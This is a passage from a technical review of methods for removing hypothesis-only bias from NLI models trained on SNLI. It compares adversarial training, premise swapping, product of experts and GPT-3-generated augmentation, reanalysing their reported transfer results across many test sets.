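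In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) trained InferSent on SNLI and tested it on 12 other test sets. They used an adversary and randomly swapped premises, as in their paper on adversarial removal, but this time derived both methods from a single objective.

An ordinary NLI model learns p(y | P, H), the probability of the label given the premise and the hypothesis, and clues in the hypothesis help it do so. Belinkov and colleagues proposed maximising the probability of the premise, given the hypothesis and the label. Clues that link the hypothesis to the label are no help with that. By Bayes' rule:

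log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H)

They treat p(P | H) as a constant, so the objective becomes the ordinary one minus log p(y | H), which measures how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label. The adversary estimates this term directly from the hypothesis vector.

Swapping premises estimates it by averaging over random premises P′. This assumes that premise and hypothesis are unrelated when the label is unknown, although SNLI's workers wrote each hypothesis about the scene in its premise. The researchers then replaced the log of the average with the average of the logs:

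−log p(y | H) = −log E[p(y | P′, H)] ≤ −E[log p(y | P′, H)]

The paper mistakenly gives this inequality in the opposite direction. Training maximises the right-hand side, which is an upper bound, and this need not raise the quantity it bounds. A model can increase the right-hand side without limit by making the original label extremely improbable for a few random premises. This may be one reason the method was unstable.

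The researchers first tried both methods on an artificial task in which a premise entails a hypothesis if both start with the same letter. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also contained an added "c". The ordinary model relied on the "c" and scored 50% on test data without it. The model trained with the adversary scored 100% whenever the weight on the adversary's updates was 3.5 or more.

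A product of experts would fail here, as it does whenever a clue always predicts the correct label. An adversary can remove the "c" from the hypothesis vector and keep the first letter, which also predicts every label. Real clues such as "sleeping" are harder to separate from the rest of the hypothesis.

### The target datasets and their labels

Eight of the targets come from outside the SNLI and MultiNLI collection efforts. Poliak and colleagues had already examined all of them for hypothesis-only bias:

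| Dataset | Sentence pairs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| SciTail | A sentence from a science text, and an exam answer rewritten as a statement | Entailment, neutral |
| ADD-ONE-RTE | A sentence, and the same sentence with one adjective added or removed | Entailed, not entailed |
| JOCI | A sentence from an existing dataset, and an automatically generated hypothesis | Likelihood from 1 to 5 |
| MPE | Four captions of one photograph, and a simplified fifth caption | The usual three |
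| SICK | Sentences derived from captions by rules | The usual three |
| DPR | A sentence with a pronoun, and the same sentence with a possible referent in its place | Entailed, not entailed |
| SPR | A sentence, and a statement such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing" | Entailed, not entailed |
| FN+ | A sentence, and a copy with one word replaced | Entailed, not entailed |

DPR, SPR and FN+ are recast datasets, which researchers created by automatically converting annotations made for other tasks. Some of their sentences are odd. In FN+, for example, "That is the way the system works" does not entail "That is the road the system works".

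The other four test sets are the two halves of MultiNLI and two challenge sets, NLI Diagnostics and SNLI-hard.

A model trained on SNLI predicts entailment, neutral or contradiction, so Belinkov and colleagues had to reconcile these labels with those of the other datasets. For datasets labelled "entailed" and "not entailed", they counted both neutral and contradiction predictions as "not entailed". For SciTail, they counted contradiction predictions as neutral. For JOCI, they converted the dataset's own labels, changing 1 to contradiction, 5 to entailment and those in between to neutral.

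They tried 36 combinations of settings for each method and chose the best for each target on that target's development data. Each column of changes below therefore describes several differently tuned models, not one model that transfers everywhere. The changes are in percentage points, and the figures for the most frequent label come from Poliak and colleagues:

| Test set | Most frequent label | Ordinary training | Adversary | Swapped premises |
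|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail | 60.0% | 58.1% | −0.5 | −7.1 |
| ADD-ONE-RTE | 85.3% | 66.2% | 0.0 | +17.3 |
| JOCI | 57.3% | 41.5% | +0.2 | −1.9 |
| MPE | 42.4% | 57.7% | +0.5 | −5.3 |
| SICK | 56.9% | 25.6% | +1.8 | +31.1 |
| DPR | 50.0% | 49.9% | +1.1 | −0.5 |
| SPR | 65.4% | 52.5% | +6.5 | +12.9 |
| FN+ | 57.5% | 50.9% | +1.6 | +6.2 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 45.9% | +1.4 | −2.1 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 47.6% | +1.7 | −3.9 |
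| NLI Diagnostics | – | 38.5% | +2.0 | +4.7 |
| SNLI-hard | – | 68.0% | −1.8 | −12.4 |

The adversary raised accuracy on nine of the 12 test sets. The average gain over all 12 was 1.2 points, almost half of it from SPR. It lowered accuracy on SNLI itself by an average of 1.1 points.

Swapping premises produced much larger gains, but these probably have little to do with inference. On SPR, SICK and FN+, the debiased models scored 65.4%, 56.8% and 57.0%, within half a point of the score from always predicting the most frequent label. On ADD-ONE-RTE, the debiased model came within 2 points of that score. The same model scored only 34.6% on SNLI, about the score from giving every example the same label. The simplest explanation is that these models predicted the same label for nearly every example, and that tuning on each target dataset selected models for which the label they predicted most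 happened to be common there.

### Which targets share SNLI's bias

Removing a bias should help most on target datasets that don't share it. To find out which do, Belinkov and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and tested it on them all. It beat the majority-class baseline only on MultiNLI, by about 10%. They concluded that MultiNLI's biases resemble SNLI's and that the other datasets' biases differ.

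The conclusion about MultiNLI is convincing, since its annotators wrote hypotheses to much the same instructions as SNLI's. The test is too strict for the other datasets. SNLI's labels are balanced, so a classifier trained on it spreads its predictions over all three labels. On ADD-ONE-RTE, where one label covers 85% of the examples, such a classifier would probably score below the baseline even if some of SNLI's clues worked there. A better test would compare the classifier's accuracy with its accuracy after shuffling its predictions among the examples. This would keep the proportions of predicted labels the same and show whether the clues carry any information.

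A reviewer of the paper also raised the problem that two datasets may share a type of bias but express it in different words. Belinkov and colleagues replied that pretrained word vectors might reduce this problem because such vectors place similar words close together.

The researchers then raised the adversary's weights, which had not exceeded 1, to between 1.5 and 5. The gains grew from 1.8 to 11.0 points on SICK and from 1.6 to 5.4 on FN+, and a loss of 0.5 points on SciTail became a gain of 2.7. The gains on MultiNLI shrank to 0.3 and 0.6 points, which is consistent with the adversary removing clues that still work on that dataset.

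Other results from the same experiment are harder to explain that way. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points on JOCI, although its biases supposedly differ from SNLI's, and by 4.2 points on SNLI-hard. Accuracy on SICK improved, but only to 36.6%, which is 20 points below the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent label.

The researchers also tested whether debiased models are a better starting point for further training. When fine-tuned on SICK, models first trained with either debiasing method did better than the ordinary model with most amounts of training data, especially very small ones. When the models were fine-tuned on MultiNLI, debiasing made little or no difference.

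### Recalculating the comparison of 2020

Stacey and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct comparison of methods on these test sets, using an InferSent model trained on SNLI. They compared a product of experts, one adversary and their ensemble of adversaries. All changes are in percentage points:

| Test set | Ordinary training | Product of experts | One adversary | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
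| ADD-ONE-RTE | 61.2% | +1.8 | −2.3 | +1.3 |
| DPR | 46.3% | 0.0 | +2.9 | +0.9 |
| FN+ | 38.4% | +0.7 | +6.8 | +12.2 |
| NLI Diagnostics | 43.1% | +0.4 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| JOCI | 40.8% | +1.1 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 53.4% | −0.3 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 52.9% | +0.8 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| MPE | 57.3% | +1.2 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| SciTail | 48.0% | −1.1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| SICK | 50.6% | +1.7 | 0.4, sign missing | −0.4 |
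| SNLI-hard | 65.7% | +4.2 | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| SNLI | 83.3% | −3.9 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| SPR | 30.4% | +9.2 | +10.3 | +13.5 |
| Average | | +1.2 | +1.6 | +2.5 |

Judging by the averages, the ensemble is twice as good as the product of experts. Stacey and colleagues (2020) take this as evidence that removing bias from the representations helps a model generalise.

But the averages include SNLI, the dataset the models trained on. That penalises the product of experts for losing accuracy where the clues work, which is a real cost but not a measure of transfer. And SPR and FN+ account for about four-fifths of the ensemble's total gain. The averages look very different without those three rows:

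| Rows included | Product of experts | One adversary | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13, average | 1.22 | 1.58 or 1.64 | 2.48 |
| Without SNLI, SPR and FN+, average | 0.98 | 0.32 or 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Also without SNLI-hard and NLI Diagnostics, average | 0.65 | 0.18 or 0.28 | 0.64 |
| All except SNLI, median | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Without the three rows, the product of experts comes first. Its lead depends on SNLI-hard, and it ties with the ensemble on the eight remaining independently collected test sets. Dropping rows after seeing the results is risky, but the median gives the same order without dropping any. These differences are too small to rank the methods, especially since the comparison doesn't include how much each score varies between runs. The recalculation does show that the ensemble's advantage comes from two recast datasets.

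### Could a shift in labels explain SPR and FN+?

On both SPR and FN+, the ordinary InferSent model scored lower than a model that always gives the same label, whichever label that is. On SPR it scored 30.4%, while always giving the more frequent label scores 65.4% and always giving the other scores 34.6%. On FN+ it scored 38.4%, compared with 57.5% and 42.5% for the two constant answers.

A model in that position can gain much accuracy just by predicting the more frequent label more often. Replacing a random 38% of its answers on SPR with that label would raise accuracy by 13.5 points, as much as the ensemble did. On FN+, replacing 64% of its answers would match the ensemble's gain of 12.2 points. This means predicting entailment more often if most of a dataset's pairs are entailed, and less often if most are not.

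Translating the labels makes such a shift easy. Stacey and colleagues (2020) matched their comparison to that of Belinkov and colleagues, so they presumably also counted both neutral and contradiction as "not entailed". A model that moved predictions from entailment to either of the other labels would then predict "not entailed" more often. Tuning on validation data could favour a setting that shifts the balance in the right direction.

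Neither group tested this inference from the scores, and the ensemble may also have improved the model's judgement on these datasets. One check would be to compare how often each model predicts entailment. Another would be to give the ordinary model the same advantage by tuning its threshold for predicting entailment on the target's development data. If that tuning alone produced most of the gain, the adversaries would explain little of it. Even with the ensemble, accuracy was only 43.9% on SPR and 50.6% on FN+, below the score for always giving the more frequent label.

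The ordinary models' scores also differ between papers, even though both groups trained the same kind of model on the same data. InferSent scored 25.6% on SICK in the 2019 experiments and 50.6% in the 2020 ones, while its SPR score was 52.5% in 2019 and 30.4% in 2020. Differences of more than 20 points between supposedly equivalent baselines make gains of one or two points hard to trust.

### Transfer with BERT

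Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues ran a similar comparison with BERT, using a hypothesis-only biased model. They left out SNLI-hard and added Quora Question Pairs, counting duplicate questions as entailment and all others as neutral. They also weighted the biased model's contribution to control the strength of the product of experts.

Both methods improved accuracy on all ten test sets other than MultiNLI, by an average of 1.2 points for focal loss and 1.1 for the product of experts. The largest gain was on SciTail, where the product of experts raised accuracy from 67.6% to 71.4%. On the two halves of MultiNLI, the product of experts lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 0.5 points, while focal loss lowered it by 0.8 on one half and made no difference on the other.

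This pattern is much more consistent than InferSent's, and it fits the finding that MultiNLI shares SNLI's bias. But the gains are small enough that tuning could account for them. The researchers chose among seven strengths using each target's development data, while the ordinary model had no strength to tune. If scores on a target vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the best of seven equally good models will beat a single one by 1.2 points on average. The same procedure produced no gain on MultiNLI, though, so luck can explain the whole pattern only if scores vary less on that dataset.

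Results on several of these test sets are also weak evidence about inference. On DPR, SPR, FN+ and JOCI, ordinary BERT scored below the majority-class baseline, which always predicts the most frequent label, and on SICK it scored only 0.2 points above it. The gains on SciTail and MPE are stronger evidence, because BERT clearly beat that baseline on both.

### From SNLI to MultiNLI

Many later papers train on SNLI and test only on MultiNLI. It is an awkward test of debiasing, because a model that gives up SNLI's clues loses something that would have helped it. The table gives the results that Stacey and colleagues (2025) collected, along with three of their own methods. All changes are in percentage points:

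| Method | Main model | Tuned on out-of-distribution data | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adversary | InferSent | Yes | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Ensemble of adversaries | InferSent | Yes | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Product of experts | BERT | Yes | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Debiased focal loss | BERT | Yes | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Regularisation using explanations | BERT | No | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Attention guided by explanations | BERT | No | +0.9 | +0.8 |
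| NILE | RoBERTa | No | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| LIREx | RoBERTa | No | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Domain-targeted augmentation | DeBERTa | No | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Uncertain examples | GPT-4o-mini | No | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Simple synthetic data | GPT-4o-mini | No | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| Complex synthetic data | GPT-4o-mini | No | +0.8 | +0.8 |

A single adversary produced the largest gain on both halves, but the model it was added to was very weak. Even with the adversary, InferSent reached only 47.2% on the matched half, about 6 points below the ordinary InferSent of the 2020 comparison. When Stacey and colleagues (2020) trained a model with one adversary themselves, it gained 0.8 points on the matched half and lost 0.5 on the mismatched half.

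The methods in the "No" rows were tested more strictly, and several still improved accuracy by about a point. They also improved much stronger models. Ordinary GPT-4o-mini gets only 13% of the matched examples wrong, so a gain of 1.2 points removes about 9% of its errors, whereas the adversary's gain of 1.4 points removed less than 3% of InferSent's errors.

Four of the "No" rows use human-written explanations of SNLI's labels. NILE and LIREx, which train models with explanations, don't improve transfer, but two methods that use explanations to guide or regularise BERT improve it slightly. Explanations therefore don't reliably improve transfer, which probably depends more on what a model learns from them than on whether it sees them.

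### Adding sentences from other domains

Domain-targeted augmentation makes the training data more varied instead of targeting a known bias. In *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, Stacey and Rei (2023) used GPT-3 to generate 47,955 sentence pairs for four of the five genres in MultiNLI's matched half. They gave it short descriptions of the genres but no examples from them. For instance, they asked for a sentence from a popular magazine article. They then asked for a hypothesis for each label.

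GPT-3's labels were unreliable, so they discarded them and used the pairs to distil a teacher trained on SNLI into a student model. For student probabilities p and teacher probabilities q, the loss is the sum of squared differences:

loss = Σ_n Σ_c (p_{n,c} − q_{n,c})²

Here n indexes the examples and c indexes the three labels. The student can therefore learn how the teacher handles unlabelled magazine or government prose.

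Stacey and Rei also tested a way to give hard examples more weight. During distillation, they repeated the SNLI examples that the student had misclassified. The table shows results for a TinyBERT student with 4.4 million parameters and a BERT teacher. The distillation results are averages over ten seeds:

| Training of the student | SNLI-hard | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
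| Ordinary, on SNLI | 57.0% | 54.2% | 55.5% |
| The same, plus generated pairs with GPT-3's labels | 56.7% | 45.6% | 46.5% |
| Distillation on SNLI | 60.0% | 55.8% | 57.7% |
| Distillation, hard examples repeated | 65.9% | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Distillation, generated pairs added | 60.3% | 57.2% | 59.9% |
| Distillation with both | 66.0% | 56.5% | 59.0% |

Repeating hard examples raised accuracy on SNLI-hard by 5.9 points but lowered it on both halves of MultiNLI by almost 2 points. The generated pairs barely changed accuracy on SNLI-hard but improved it on MultiNLI. A gain on a challenge set is therefore a poor predictor of transfer, even when both tests use the same model.

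The generated pairs helped more on the mismatched half than on the matched one, even though they came from descriptions of the matched genres. This suggests that the student benefited from variety in general. Using the intended labels for GPT-3's pairs lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by about 9 points.

The generated pairs help stronger models less than the comparison table suggests. DeBERTa's gains of 1.2 and 1.4 points on the two halves come partly from learning from several teachers at once. Distillation from the same teachers without the generated pairs gained 0.7 points on each half, so the pairs added 0.5 and 0.7.

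### When debiasing improves transfer

A simple calculation helps to explain why these results vary. Suppose the ordinary model follows a clue on a share *c* of the target's examples, and the clue is right on a share *q* of those. The debiased model gets a share *a* of the same examples right, and debiasing lowers accuracy over the whole dataset by *d* through its effect on the other examples. The overall change in accuracy is then:

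change = c × (a − q) − d

If *c* is 10%, *a* is 70% and *d* is half a point, accuracy rises by 3.2 points when the clue is uninformative in the target dataset and right a third of the time. It rises by 5.5 points when the clue is misleading and right only 10% of the time. It falls by 1.5 points when the clue is right 80% of the time, as it might be in a dataset with the same bias.

**The target should lack the source's bias or reverse it.** This keeps *q* low and is the best supported of the three conditions. BERT improved on all ten other test sets but on neither half of MultiNLI, and stronger adversaries helped less on MultiNLI but more on most other targets. The support is still only moderate, because researchers tuned these methods on the targets and, in the first InferSent experiment, performance improved more on MultiNLI than on JOCI, MPE or DPR. The clearest evidence for targets with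 a reversed bias comes from SNLI-hard, which is reversed by construction and was not independently collected.

**The biased model should capture that bias and little else.** Otherwise debiasing also discourages sound inference, lowering *a* and raising *d*. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Overly strong biased models made the main model worse even on MultiNLI's own test data, but none of these transfer experiments compared biased models of different strengths. The closest transfer evidence comes from swapping premises, which also penalises some correct answers. This method lowered scores by 2 to 7 points on MultiNLI, MPE and SciTail, although its instability could also have caused the drop.

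**Enough varied training data should remain.** A model that no longer relies on a clue needs other examples to learn what to use instead. Stacey and Rei provide the most direct evidence. When their student model trained only on SNLI, repeating hard examples lowered its scores on the two halves of MultiNLI by 1.7 and 1.8 points. The drops were only 0.6 and 0.9 points when it also trained on the generated pairs. These results average ten seeds and compare otherwise identical procedures, so they support the condition fairly well for a small student. The condition is less certain for larger models, which have already seen varied text in pretraining, and for filters such as AFLite, whose effect on independently collected NLI data is untested.
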